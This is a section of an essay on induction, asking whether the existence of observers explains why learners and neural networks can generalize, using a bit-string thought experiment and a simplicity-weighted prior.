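### Worlds that contain observers

A more speculative explanation is that only a world with regularities could contain anyone to ask the question, because living things survive by predicting their surroundings. On this view, we shouldn't be surprised that a learner can compress our world.

However, observers need only a regular past, and generalization also requires regularity in new cases. Suppose a world is a long string of 0s and 1s, all strings are equally likely, and observers exist only where the first 1,000 bits follow a pattern. The next bit continues the pattern in exactly half of the worlds with observers. Their own existence therefore gives observers no reason to expect the pattern to last, just as four labels in the three-bit example gave no information about the other labels.

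One reader of Furman's essay reluctantly suggested a stronger version, in which the probability of each possible observation halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A program that breaks the pattern at the 1,001st bit has to specify where the break occurs, which takes about ten bits, so that world is roughly 1,000 times less likely than one where the pattern continues. This version gives the right prediction, but only because it assumes from the start that simple worlds are more probable.

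The probabilities also depend on the language the programs are written in. Another suggestion from the same discussion is to use the observer's own make-up as the language. The claim then becomes that observers find their world simple by their own standards. This might explain why people see patterns in the world. It would explain the success of neural networks only if their standard of simplicity were close to ours, and the two standards differ on at least one function, parity, which people can describe in a sentence but ordinary networks struggle to learn.
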